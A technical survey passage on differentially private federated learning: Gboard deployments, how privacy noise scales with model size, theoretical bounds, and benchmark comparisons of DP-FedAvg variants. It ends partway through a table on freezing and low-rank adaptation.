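On real phones, BLT mostly gave stronger privacy at similar quality. The models in this table have about 6.4 million parameters and rank candidate words while the user types. The ε values are for δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

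| Language | Estimated phones | ε of the earlier model | ε of the model launched by May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | not given | 1.23 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | no guarantee | 2.74 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 9.01 | 4.00 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 9.56 | 8.19 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 10 million | not given | 11.58 |

The Brazilian population is large enough to supply 6,500 phones per round for about 2,550 rounds without reusing any. The model trained for 2,000 rounds, and each phone took part at most once. The Mexican model has a much weaker guarantee despite its population of 10 million phones. The guarantee also depends on the number of rounds and the gaps between a phone's contributions.

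With DP-FTRL, unlike with random sampling, extra computation can also improve privacy directly. If the server doubles both the number of phones per round and z, the noise in the average stays the same. Each phone then takes part about twice as often, which roughly doubles ρ when its contributions are far apart, but doubling z divides ρ by four. McMahan, Xu and Zhang tested this in Brazil by raising the number of phones from 6,500 to 12,000 and z from 8.7 to 16.1. Accuracy was unchanged within the margin of error, and ε fell from 1.25 to 0.98.

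By May 2025, Google had replaced every federated language model in Gboard with a differentially private one.

### Gboard in 2026

Google has since moved this training from phones to the system described earlier, which runs in sealed sections of its servers' processors. Daly and colleagues compared an English model from the new system with the one in production, testing each on 3.5 million phones. The new model had ρ = 0.215 (ε of about 4 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰), and the old one had ρ = 0.641 (ε of about 7.5 at the same δ). Users typed at the same speed and corrected words at the same rate with both models. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

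The new system also uses data from more phones. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, 35.5 million phones were available at some point during 38 days, but only 8.5 million contributed. Phones that were often available, or available when few others were, had a better chance of being chosen. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of it, with no bias towards particular phones.

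This may eventually make random sampling possible, because the training program already holds every upload and can draw a random sample from a known population. To hide that sample from the operator, Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads in a way that outsiders can verify, or having the program open more uploads than it uses. Either method would let Google count random sampling towards the guarantee and so report a smaller ε for the same noise.

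Most of the published evidence on private federated training at this scale comes from Google. Apple has used federated learning to train models for its keyboard and Siri, and Meta has built its own federated system, but Daly and colleagues give no privacy levels for either company.

All the language models in these deployments have at most 10 million parameters. They have to run on a phone and respond as fast as people type, and until recently phones also had to do the training. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models would need graphics processors inside the sealed environment and faster communication between machines. The team has not yet tested how much noise such models would tolerate.

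## Why would a larger model need more clients?

The keyboard models in the previous section had at most 10 million parameters, while many current models have billions. The server adds a separate random number to every parameter, so a larger model receives more noise in total, even though model size doesn't enter the privacy accounting.

### The length of the noise

Each parameter of the averaged update receives noise with standard deviation zS/m. The noise on all d parameters together is a vector. With thousands of parameters or more, its length hardly varies from round to round and is about

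zS√d/m.

Clipping limits every update to length S, so their average can't be longer than S. The noise is therefore at least z√d/m times as long as the averaged update. Changing the clipping norm doesn't lower this minimum, because S cancels out of the ratio. The table gives the noise length at z = 1 for four sizes of network.

| Network | Parameters d | Noise with 80 clients per round | Noise with 5,000 clients per round | Clients per round for noise of length S |
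|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer image classifier | 159,000 | 5S | 0.08S | 400 |
| Next-word LSTM | 1.35 million | 15S | 0.23S | 1,160 |
| ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier | 11.1 million | 42S | 0.67S | 3,300 |
| A billion-parameter model | 1 billion | 395S | 6.3S | 31,600 |

A network with 100 times as many parameters needs ten times as many clients per round to keep the same ratio of noise to update. The two image classifiers and the figure of 80 clients per round come from experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The LSTM with 5,000 clients per round is the keyboard model, which was trained on Reddit posts and lost almost no accuracy.

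The MNIST experiment fits this pattern. Assuming the network had 199,210 parameters, the estimated noise fell from about 10S with 100 clients to 3S with 1,000 and 0.9S with 10,000, while accuracy rose from 78% to 96%.

### Why training can work when the noise is longer than the update

A ratio of 42 overstates the harm, because a random vector in a space with millions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. For ResNet-18 with 80 clients, the noise has length 42S, but its component along the averaged update is only about S/80. The noise therefore leaves the update nearly unchanged and mostly moves the model in perpendicular directions. The harm depends on how sensitive the model's error is to changes in those directions.

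Noise also partly cancels out across rounds. Over T rounds, the total noise grows only by a factor of √T, while updates that keep pointing the same way grow by a factor of T. At z = 1 and 80 clients per round, the total update could catch up with the noise after about 25 rounds for the small classifier and about 1,700 for ResNet-18. Google trained keyboard models with 6.4 million parameters using 6,500 phones per round and z = 7. The models work well even though each noise vector that the server draws is about 2.7 times as long as S.

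In other respects the ratio is too optimistic, because it compares the noise with the longest possible average, and clients' updates often point in different directions. If 80 clients send updates of length S in mutually perpendicular directions, the average is only 0.11S long. Late in training, when updates differ most, the real ratio can be many times higher than in the table.

Under the leading-order rule, keeping ε fixed over T rounds also requires z to grow with √T. Each round's noise is then √T times as long, the total noise grows in proportion to T, and the advantage of cancellation disappears. Substituting the rule into the noise length gives the ratio of the total noise to the longest possible total update:

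2√(d ln(1/δ)) / (Kε).

This ratio does not depend on the number of rounds or the number of clients per round. For a given model and privacy level, only increasing K, the total number of clients, can lower it. With the 1,920 clients in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and a privacy level of ε = 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the ratio is about 0.9 for the small classifier and 7.8 for ResNet-18.

The argument assumes that privacy loss keeps growing from round to round. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergent Differential Privacy Analysis for General Federated Learning*, prove that this loss can level off. With one common schedule for reducing the step size, their measure of privacy loss after any number of rounds is at most 1.41 times its value after one. If this held for clients, long training could average out the noise with little extra privacy loss. But their result protects a single example,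 and it bounds only what can be learned from the last model alone, whereas clients in federated learning also receive all the earlier models.

### The convergence theorem

The bound by Zhang and colleagues on how fast DP-FedAvg learns, introduced earlier for its clipping error, also shows how the error depends on model size. It limits the squared length of the gradient, averaged over all rounds and weighted by how strongly clipping shrinks the updates. A small value means training has reached a point where the loss is nearly flat.

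Some notation is needed. Each client takes J local steps of size η_l, and the server multiplies the averaged update by η_g, which is 1 in ordinary federated averaging. L limits how quickly any client's gradient can change as the parameters change. The variance of the gradient is σ_l² between a client's random batches, and σ_g² limits how far any client's gradient is from the overall one. Leaving out factors that are at most 1, the bound is the sum of these terms:

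| Source of error | Term |
|---|---|
| Distance still to go | 4(f₀ − f*) / (η_g η_l J T) |
| Clients drifting apart during local training | 12.5 η_l² L J (σ_l² + 6J σ_g²) |
| Random batches | 6 η_g η_l L σ_l² / m |
| Privacy noise | (2 η_g L / (η_l J)) × (zS√d/m)² |
| Clipping | grows with the differences between the clients' clipping factors |

Here f₀ is the error of the starting model and f* is a lower limit on the error of any model. The first three terms also apply to federated averaging without privacy, and they shrink with more rounds, smaller local steps or more clients. The privacy term contains the squared length of the noise vector, so it is proportional to d. The length is squared because, to a first approximation, a random step is as likely to lower the error as to raise it, so the average increase in error comes from curvature and grows with the square of the step length. Model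 size does not appear in the clipping term.

The server can reduce the privacy term by lowering η_g, but the model then moves less per round and the first term rises. Write A for η_g η_l J T, the total step size over the whole of training. Once the noise is large enough for (ε, δ)-privacy, the first term is proportional to 1/A and the privacy term to A × d ln(1/δ)/(K²ε²). They balance when A is about Kε/√(d ln(1/δ)). The other terms can be made small by taking many small steps, which leaves a best rate of about

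√d / (Kε),

up to logarithmic factors. This is the same combination as in the ratio above. To keep the bound unchanged when moving from the small classifier to ResNet-18, the total number of clients would have to rise by a factor of 8.4, from 1,920 to about 16,000.

The theorem assumes that gradients change smoothly and never exceed a fixed length G. The rate also assumes a clipping norm so high that clipping never shortens an update. Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't meet this condition, because they set the clipping norm to half the average update length. Common networks also violate the smoothness assumption because their activation functions have kinks.

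Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem only gives an upper bound on how badly training can go, so it doesn't show that ResNet-18 will lose more accuracy than a small classifier. L, G and how far training still has to go also differ between networks, and a larger network may fit the data better to begin with. Zhang and colleagues add that, in the worst case, L can grow exponentially with the number of layers, which would make deep networks more sensitive to noise than their size alone suggests.

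### Is the cost unavoidable?

Only a lower bound can show that larger models necessarily need more clients. Das and colleagues cite one for convex problems, where the error is bowl-shaped and has no false minima. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta showed in 2014 that, with K protected units and gradients of limited length, the worst-case gap between a private solution and the best one is proportional to √d/(Kε), where d is the number of model parameters. No private algorithm can do better on every such problem.

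Newer work extends this to clients that hold many examples. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization and Mean Estimation with Heavy Tails*, proves upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors. With K clients and n examples each, the gap is proportional to

1/√(Kn) + √d/(Kε√n),

plus a term for rare, very large gradients. The first part is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. The cost of privacy is the larger of the two whenever d exceeds Kε², however many examples each client holds. At ε = 1, it is 1.3 times the ordinary error for the 1.35-million-parameter LSTM with 763,430 users, and 76 times for ResNet-18 with 1,920 clients.

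If d rises 100-fold, the formula requires 10 times as many clients or 100 times as many examples per client to keep the error due to privacy constant. More examples help because they make a client's average gradient more predictable. Lowy's algorithm for estimating an average uses half the clients to find the approximate centre of these average gradients, then clips those of the other clients around it, which allows a smaller clipping limit and less noise. This works if all clients' data come from the same distribution, as the theory assumes. With non-IID data, the clients' average gradients still differ however many examples each client holds.

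Some earlier algorithms of this kind also needed more clients for larger models before their guarantees applied at all. *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Lowy, Liu and Asi, 2024) removed this requirement. For a million examples in total and a smooth loss, it also cut the number of gradient calculations from at least a billion to roughly 6 million, ignoring constants. In Lowy's newest result, about 1/ε clients are enough for the guarantees to apply, up to logarithmic factors. The error still grows with √d, so a large model trained with that many clients can be too inaccurate to be useful.

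Auddy, Peng and Paul (2026), in *Statistical Limits and Efficient Algorithms for Differentially Private Federated Learning*, also prove nearly matching bounds, but for a different kind of privacy. They say some of their methods have client-level privacy, but their definition protects one data point at each client. Each client also adds its own noise, because the server isn't trusted. They measure privacy by μ. A guarantee of μ makes two datasets as hard to tell apart as two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart.

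In Auddy and colleagues' bounds, a client with n examples contributes as much information as the smaller of n and n²μ²/d examples would without privacy, ignoring constants and logarithms. A linear digit classifier for MNIST has d = 7,850 parameters, so at μ = 0.5 a client's 600 images would count as about 11. Larger models therefore need more data per client or more clients for example-level privacy too. The bounds require an error with a single, clearly curved minimum, and Auddy and colleagues state that the bounds don't hold for neural networks.

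### Do useful gradients lie in a few directions?

The lower bounds describe the worst case, in which every parameter matters, and neural networks may be much easier. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that after a short period of training, the gradient lies mostly in the few directions in which the error curves most sharply, about as many as there are classes in the data. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024), restricting training to about 750 or 1,000 well-chosen directions barely harmed the final test error.

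If only 100 directions in parameter space have much effect on the model's error, the relevant noise is much smaller than the total. Its length is zS√100/m, which is S/8 with 80 clients at z = 1, whether the network has 159,000 parameters or 11 million.

*When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this idea for convex problems with example-level privacy. Let G_k be the greatest length a gradient can have after its components in the k most important directions are removed. If G_k falls faster than 1/√k, the error of ordinary private training does not depend on d, and the algorithm does not have to identify those directions.

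However, the error in the new bound falls more slowly as the number of examples N grows. If G_k falls as 1/k, the error is proportional to x^(2/3), where x = √(ln(1/δ))/(Nε), compared with x√d in the standard bound. For 10,000 examples, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and ignoring constants, the new bound gives 0.003 for any model size, while the standard one gives 0.07 for 159,000 parameters and 0.6 for 11.1 million.

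Li and colleagues then fine-tuned about 7 million parameters of a pretrained language model at ε = 8. They collected the gradients of 2,000 updates, found their main directions and trained again, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay in the top 100 directions. The model performed as well as before even though the noise still affected all 7 million parameters, so nearly all of the noise was harmless for this task.

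The measurements support the theorem less well than this result suggests. The strength of the k-th direction fell roughly as k^(−0.6). If that trend holds across all 2,000 gradients, the part of a typical gradient outside the top 100 directions is about 45% as long as the whole gradient, but the theorem's condition allows at most 10%. Random batches may explain some of the excess. Li and colleagues say they haven't fully validated the condition, and fine-tuning a pretrained model may be an unusually favourable case.

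Training from scratch gives a less favourable picture. Zhang (2026), in *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?*, found that 10% of a network's parameters held 86.4% of the squared length of its gradient. Freezing the other 90% would lose 13.6% of the signal but remove 90% of the squared noise, which reduces the total error of a step whenever the noise is more than about 0.4 times as long as the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, private training of all parameters at ε = 1 reached 55.2% accuracy. Updating only a subset raised accuracy to 64.4% when the parameters were chosen using a short private warm-up, and to 63.2% when they were chosen at random. The large gain from freezing parameters at random indicates that noise in the unimportant directions is harmful.

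Confining the noise to the useful directions requires finding them, and the privacy noise can hide them. *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compares the gradient of one language model layer before and after adding the noise. When the signal was weak, the noisy gradient looked the same as pure noise, so analyzing its main directions could not have recovered the signal. More clients per round would lower the noise and make the directions easier to find, so a small federation gains least from this approach.

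Li et al. and Zhang (2026) trained on pooled data and protected individual examples. A client's update after many local steps on non-IID data may spread over more directions than a gradient from pooled data, because each client moves the model towards its own examples.

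## How does the scheme perform on image benchmarks with larger networks?

If the noise grows with the size of the model, larger networks should lose more accuracy unless more clients take part. Zhang and colleagues proved a convergence theorem that supports this prediction and also tested it on images. They simulated 1,920 clients, sampled 80 per round and trained networks of up to 11.1 million parameters from random starting values. The largest network lost the most accuracy to noise, but it was still the most accurate on the harder of the two datasets.

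### Small networks lose to clipping, large ones to noise

To separate the two costs, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times, with the same settings throughout:

- with ordinary federated averaging,
- with clipping but no noise,
- with both clipping and noise.

Each sampled client took 32 local steps on batches of up to 64 images. The clipping norm S was half the average update length in the ordinary run, so clipping shortened most updates. The guarantee was ε = 1.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, with one exception.

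The easier dataset was the digit part of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Each client had 125 of the 240,000 training images, and most of a client's images showed only two digits. The tables give accuracy losses in percentage points, and the last column is the accuracy of ordinary training minus both losses.

| Network (EMNIST digits) | Parameters | Layers | Accuracy, ordinary training | Lost to clipping | Lost to noise | Private accuracy |
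|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 159,000 | 2 | 94.0% | 1.84 | 0.29 | 91.9% |
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 7 | 96.4% | 1.47 | 0.16 | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 24 | 97.8% | 0.35 | 1.62 | 95.8% |
| ResNet-18 (ε = 5) | 11.1 million | 18 | 95.2% | −0.15 | 3.76 | 91.6% |

The harder dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The clients' data were IID, and each client held 500 images, 50 of each kind.

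| Network (CIFAR-10) | Parameters | Layers | Accuracy, ordinary training | Lost to clipping | Lost to noise | Private accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 616,000 | 2 | 51.9% | 7.39 | 0.90 | 43.6% |
| AlexNet | 3.3 million | 7 | 66.0% | 4.83 | −0.18 | 61.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 18 | 76.4% | 0.53 | 5.15 | 70.7% |

On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's lead over the two-layer network grew from 24 to 27 points under the scheme, because clipping lowered the small network's accuracy more than noise lowered ResNet-18's. On the digits, the small networks already did well, which left little room for a larger one to improve. ResNet-18 finished last there, even though its weaker guarantee of ε = 5 allowed roughly a third as much noise.

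Neither parameter count nor depth alone predicts how much accuracy a network loses to noise. AlexNet has more parameters than MobileNetV2 but lost only a tenth as much on the digits. ResNet-18 lost more than the deeper MobileNetV2, even though ResNet-18 had the weaker privacy guarantee. Zhang and colleagues suspect that both parameter count and depth matter, and they recommend networks with enough structure but not too many parameters or layers. Their four networks differ in too many ways to separate the two effects. A cleaner test would vary only the width or depth of one design.

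Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy of around 60% has a sampling error of about half a point. AlexNet's apparent gain of 0.18 points from noise is well within that error.

### Why clipping barely affects ResNet-18

Clipping changes the direction of the average update only when it shrinks the clients' updates by different factors. Zhang and colleagues plotted the length of every client's update in one round and found that ResNet-18's updates had similar lengths, while AlexNet's varied much more. Clipping shrank all of ResNet-18's updates by about half, so the direction of their average barely changed.

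They also ran the clipping test on data with different splits between clients. These are the points lost to clipping alone, with no noise:

| Dataset | Network | IID split | Non-IID split |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | AlexNet | 0.19 | 3.60 |
| EMNIST digits | ResNet-18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 4.83 | 7.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.53 | 1.55 |

The EMNIST rows are the better test of skewed data. In the non-IID version of EMNIST, two digits made up 460 of each client's 500 images. In the non-IID version of CIFAR-10, each client had 50 images instead of 500 but still had five from each class, so this row mostly measures the effect of having less data.

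Both changes to the data lowered ResNet-18's accuracy far more than clipping did. Before any clipping, skewed data lowered it from 99.6% to 95.4% on the digits, and the smaller client datasets lowered it from 76.4% to 59.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Training for flatter solutions

Several groups have since tried to recover the accuracy lost to noise. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning*, looked for flatter models, which lose less accuracy when noise is added. Suppose two trained models are equally accurate, but moving a parameter by x raises the error by x² in the flatter one and by 25x² in the sharper one. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 then raises the average error by 0.01 in the flatter model and by 0.25 in the sharper one.

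Their method, DP-FedSAM, changes only the clients' local training. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation, in which each local step has three parts:

1. The client computes the gradient and moves the parameters a short distance uphill, to a nearby point with a higher error.
2. It computes the gradient again at that point.
3. It returns to its starting point and takes its step with the new gradient.

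If the error rises steeply nearby, the new gradient is large and pushes the model away, so training tends to settle in flatter regions. Each step needs two gradients, which takes about twice the computation. Clipping, noise and privacy accounting stay the same. Shi and colleagues also found that the clients' updates became shorter, so clipping removed less.

Each of 500 clients held 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and 50 clients were sampled per round. ResNet-18 trained for 300 rounds with z = 0.95, and each sampled client made 30 passes over its data per round. The paper's accounting formula gives an ε of about 11 at δ = 1/500. That δ is far too large by the standard discussed earlier, since δ times the number of clients is 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε would be about 15.

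Their tests also cover CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 kinds of objects, and two other repairs described below. These are the test accuracies for ResNet-18:

| Method | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, strongly non-IID | CIFAR-100, IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DP-FedAvg | 50.9% | 48.0% | 17.5% |
| Penalty on long updates | 52.6% | 47.7% | 18.5% |
| Penalty and sparsification | 53.5% | 51.2% | 19.6% |
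| Random sparsification (Fed-SMP) | 50.6% | 48.1% | 17.7% |
| Largest-entry sparsification (Fed-SMP) | 53.3% | 49.9% | 19.1% |
| DP-FedSAM | 55.6% | 53.9% | 20.6% |
| DP-FedSAM with sparsification | 58.8% | 54.9% | 22.3% |

DP-FedSAM gained about 5 points on IID data and 6 on strongly non-IID data. The gain depends on the privacy level, however. On moderately non-IID CIFAR-10 data, the methods compared as follows:

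| ε | Plain DP-FedAvg | DP-FedSAM | DP-FedSAM with sparsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38.2% | 39.9% | 39.0% |
| 6 | 43.9% | 47.9% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 46.7% | 51.3% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 56.4% |

At ε = 4, flatter solutions gained less than 2 points, so the method helps least where the privacy guarantee is strongest and the loss is greatest.

The figures for the competing methods are less reliable. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, two rows exactly repeat the accuracies and error margins of two other methods, which suggests a copying mistake. The gap between DP-FedSAM and plain DP-FedAvg appears consistently across three datasets, so it is better supported than the ranking of the competing methods.

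### Shorter and sparser updates

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Local Regularization and Sparsification*, argue for limiting the length of updates during training, before the server clips them. They add a penalty on long updates to the clients' training objective and combine it with sparsification, which sets the less important entries of an update to zero.

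Keeping only 0.8 and −0.5 from the update (0.8, 0.1, −0.5, 0.1) preserves 98% of its squared length. If the server then adds noise to two entries instead of four, the expected squared length of the noise halves. *Federated Learning with Sparsified Model Perturbation* (2022) applies this idea in Fed-SMP, where clients sparsify their updates before adding noise.

The difficulty is that the choice of entries can itself reveal something about the client. There are three ways to handle this:

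- **Choose at random.** The positions carry no information about anyone's data, so if all clients in a round use the same positions, the others need no noise. But a random choice drops important entries as often as unimportant ones. In the table above, this did no better than plain DP-FedAvg on CIFAR-10.
- **Choose the largest entries before adding noise.** This keeps the most signal, but the positions depend on private data, so the privacy accounting has to cover them too.
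- **Choose the largest entries after adding noise.** If the server does this to the noisy sum, it costs no extra privacy, because it uses only an output that is already private. But in a large network the noise decides which entries are largest.

The last problem is severe for ResNet-18. In Shi and colleagues' set-up with S = 0.2, each client's share of the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.027 per parameter. A clipped update of length 0.2, spread over 11.1 million parameters, has entries of about 0.00006. The largest 40% of the noisy entries are therefore mostly those with the largest noise, and they hold about 87% of the squared noise.

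This makes it hard to explain why sparsification added 3 points to DP-FedSAM. The DP-FedSAM algorithm adds noise before sparsifying, but its privacy argument assumes the opposite order. Sparsifying first would leave much less noise in the update, which could explain the gain, but then the stated ε would not account for what the positions of the kept coordinates reveal.

### Sampling clients by privacy need

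If some clients insist on ε = 2 and others would accept ε = 12, plain DP-FedAvg has to give everyone ε = 2. Xu and colleagues, whose formula for fixed-size samples appeared in the accounting section, instead group clients by their required ε. The server handles each group's updates separately and adds noise to match that group's ε. It also samples the stricter groups less often, which lowers the noise they need.

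They tested this with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using 600 clients, 60 per round and 100 rounds. A third of the clients required ε = 2, a third ε = 6 and a third ε = 12. The best sampling rates came to about 7, 19 and 34 clients per round from the three groups. The squared noise multiplier for the strictest group then fell from 3.52 to 0.98. Adding one change at a time gave these accuracies:

| Training | Accuracy |
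|---|---|
| No privacy | 56.4% |
| Plain DP-FedAvg, ε = 2 for everyone | 32.1% |
| Separate noise for each group | 34.0% |
| Separate noise and adjusted sampling rates | 38.0% |
| The same with sparsification | 38.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from weaker protection for two thirds of the clients, who had ε = 2 under plain DP-FedAvg. The full method gained 2.4 points over plain DP-FedAvg when half the clients required ε = 2 and only a sixth accepted ε = 12, and 7.4 points when those proportions were reversed. If all clients wanted the same protection, sparsification would be the only remaining source of improvement.

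Sparsification added 0.7 points, about as much as the results varied between runs. Here the server sparsifies each group's noisy sum, which is safe but has the problem described above. In pure Gaussian noise, the smallest 20% of entries account for only 0.4% of the squared noise, so dropping them removes almost none of it.

The method did much better on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. With 6,000 clients and a three-layer network, accuracy was 40.8% under plain DP-FedAvg at ε = 0.5, 71.1% with groups at ε = 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and 84.1% without privacy. Raising the clipping norm S by half, which also raises the noise by half, cut plain DP-FedAvg's accuracy to 26.1%.

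### Noise in wavelet coefficients

Ranaweera, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy*, report larger gains, but their guarantee doesn't hold. Their method, DP-FedAvg-WAV, applies a Haar wavelet transform to the parameters, which replaces each pair of neighbouring numbers with their average and half their difference. For example, (4, 8) becomes 6 and −2, and the original numbers are 6 − 2 and 6 + 2. The transform repeats this step on the averages until one overall average remains. The server adds noise to that average and the half-differences, with less noise for those that summarise more parameters, and then reverses the transform.

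Ranaweera and colleagues simulated 100 clients with convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 6.0%, 6.7% and 16.3% higher than with plain DP-FedAvg at low, medium and high noise. It was also 2.0% to 5.9% higher than with a dynamic version of DP-FedAvg, which adjusts the noise during training.

The wavelet scheme adds too little noise to the overall average of the summed updates. Suppose a model has a million parameters and one client's update raises each of them by S/1,000, so that the update has length S. The client then shifts the overall average by S/1,000. The noise on that average has a standard deviation of only zS/1,000,000, so at z = 1 the shift is 1,000 times as large as the noise. Anyone who averages the parameters could tell whether the client took part. With ordinary noise, the standard deviation would be zS/1,000, about the same size as the shift.

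Another problem is that the clients clip individual gradients during local training but never the whole update. The noise is scaled to the limit for one gradient, but after 50 passes over its data, a client's update can be much longer than that limit. The accuracy gains therefore come from a method that adds too little noise for the stated ε.

### CIFAR-100 and other recent results

On CIFAR-100, Shi and colleagues' plain DP-FedAvg reached only 17.5% accuracy at an ε of about 11, and their best variant reached 22.3%. Random guessing would give 1%. Each of their 500 clients held 100 images, an average of one per class. A client's update therefore contains little information about any single class, and the updates from 50 clients have to outweigh the noise with about 50 images of each class.

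*DP-FedPGN* (2025) also looks for flat solutions, but in the joint model, not just in each client's own. Clients add a penalty on the length of the gradient to their training objective. With ResNet-10, a smaller network, it reached 23.8% accuracy on strongly non-IID CIFAR-100 data. Smoothing the noise made no real difference (23.4%).

*DP-FedAdamW* (2026) gives much higher accuracies for plain DP-FedAvg with ResNet-18: 71.7% and 60.4% on two splits of CIFAR-10, and 31.1% and 25.0% on two splits of CIFAR-100. These can't be compared with Shi and colleagues' figures, because the accuracy table gives the privacy level only as (ε, δ), without values. Smoothing raised the CIFAR-100 figures to 35.9% and 28.7%, but the CIFAR-10 figures by less than a point. Both methods ran in the same set-up, so the comparison suggests that a repair such as smoothing can add several points on one dataset and almost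 nothing on another.

### Why the same network reaches 71% or 32%

The first six rows below show the main client-level results for networks trained from scratch. The last two rows can't be compared with them, for the reasons given in the ε column.

| Source | Dataset and network | Clients (per round) | ε | No privacy | Plain DP-FedAvg | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,920 (80) | 1.5 | 76.4% | 70.7% | none tested |
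| Xu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 600 (60) | 2; groups up to 12 | 56.4% | 32.1% | 38.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 500 (50) | about 11 | none given | 50.9% | 58.8% |
| Shi and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 500 (50) | about 11 | none given | 17.5% | 22.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | SVHN, three-layer network | 6,000 (300) | 0.5; groups up to 3 | 84.1% | 40.8% | 71.1% |
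| Zhang and colleagues | EMNIST digits, ResNet-18 | 1,920 (80) | 5 | 95.2% | 91.6% | none tested |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100 | not comparable: protects one example, no ε | 75.4% (almost no noise) | 62.0% | none tested |
| Ranaweera and colleagues | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 100 | not comparable: guarantee fails | not used here | not used here | 6.0% to 16.3% above DP-FedAvg |

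The ε values are too low even in the comparable rows. All three groups draw a fixed number of clients per round but calculate the noise as if they used Poisson sampling. Correcting for this raises ε from 1.5 to a little over 3 for Zhang and colleagues, and from 2 to about 4 for Xu and colleagues. The correction would be much larger for Shi and colleagues, whose noise multiplier is below 1.

The gap between the CIFAR-10 results is far too wide for this to explain. Xu and colleagues also ran plain DP-FedAvg at ε = 1.5 and got 29.6%, 41 points below Zhang and colleagues' result for the same network at the same stated ε. About 20 of those points are the difference between their non-private baselines, 56.4% for Xu and colleagues and 76.4% for Zhang and colleagues. The other 21 are there because clipping and noise reduced accuracy more in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

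One reason for the larger loss is the number of clients. For ResNet-18 at ε = 1.5, the ratio of total noise to the longest possible total update, from the previous section, is about 8 with Zhang and colleagues' 1,920 clients and about 20 with Xu and colleagues' 600.

Shi and colleagues' experiment doesn't fit this explanation. Their ratio is only about 3, because they accept a much weaker guarantee, yet their accuracy is 20 points lower than Zhang and colleagues'. The data probably explains the gap. Shi and colleagues' clients hold 100 images each and Xu and colleagues' hold about 83, with no image shared between clients. Zhang and colleagues' clients can hold 500 only because each image is given to about 19 clients, much as in the larger MNIST runs. A round of 80 clients therefore covers roughly 55% of the training set. If no image were repeated, each of the 1,920 clients would hold 26.

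Clients with more images produce more similar updates, so the average update is larger relative to the noise. Sun and colleagues' experiment supports the idea that adding clients with their own data helps. Each client held 500 images, and the number of clients varied between runs. At a fixed noise level per client, accuracy was 53.8% with 50 clients and 62.0% with 100. Compared with almost noise-free training, the noise lowered accuracy by 17 points with 50 clients and 13 with 100. On MNIST, the same noise lowered the accuracy of a much smaller network by only 3.0 and 1.6 points, respectively.

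Shi and colleagues split EMNIST among 100 to 700 clients. Accuracy was generally worse with few clients, because the noise was larger, but it could also fall at 700, because each client had less data.

The CIFAR-10 training set has enough images for at most 100 clients to hold 500 each without overlap. Repeating Zhang and colleagues' experiment with separate data for every client would require 960,000 labelled images, about 19 times as many as it contains.

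## Do pretrained or partly frozen models change the result?

Adding clients is the surest way to outweigh the noise, but a benchmark has a limited number of images to divide among clients, and a hospital network has a limited number of hospitals. Clients can instead reduce what they need to learn from private data by starting from a model pretrained on public data and adapting it to their task. They can also freeze most of the model and train a small part, so that the server adds noise to fewer parameters. Most recent work does both, because freezing parameters only makes sense if they are already useful.

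### How much noise does freezing remove?

ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of them. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, that layer has 512 × 10 weights and 10 constants, or 5,130 of the network's 11.1 million parameters. The length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so training only the last layer shortens it by a factor of √(11,100,000/5,130), or about 47. By the earlier formula for total noise, training the last layer with 41 clients gives the same ratio of noise to update as training the whole network with 1,920.

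Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a compromise between the two. It keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W is 768 × 768 and the rank is 16, B is 768 × 16 and A is 16 × 768, so clients train 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824.

The next table compares these options for ResNet-18 and ViT-Base, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The adapters are on two matrices in each of ViT-Base's 12 layers. The noise length assumes z = 1, and the last column assumes 1,920 clients, ε = 1.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

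| What clients train | Parameters d | Noise length, 80 clients per round | Total noise relative to the longest possible total update |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ResNet-18 | 11.1 million | 42S | 7.8 |
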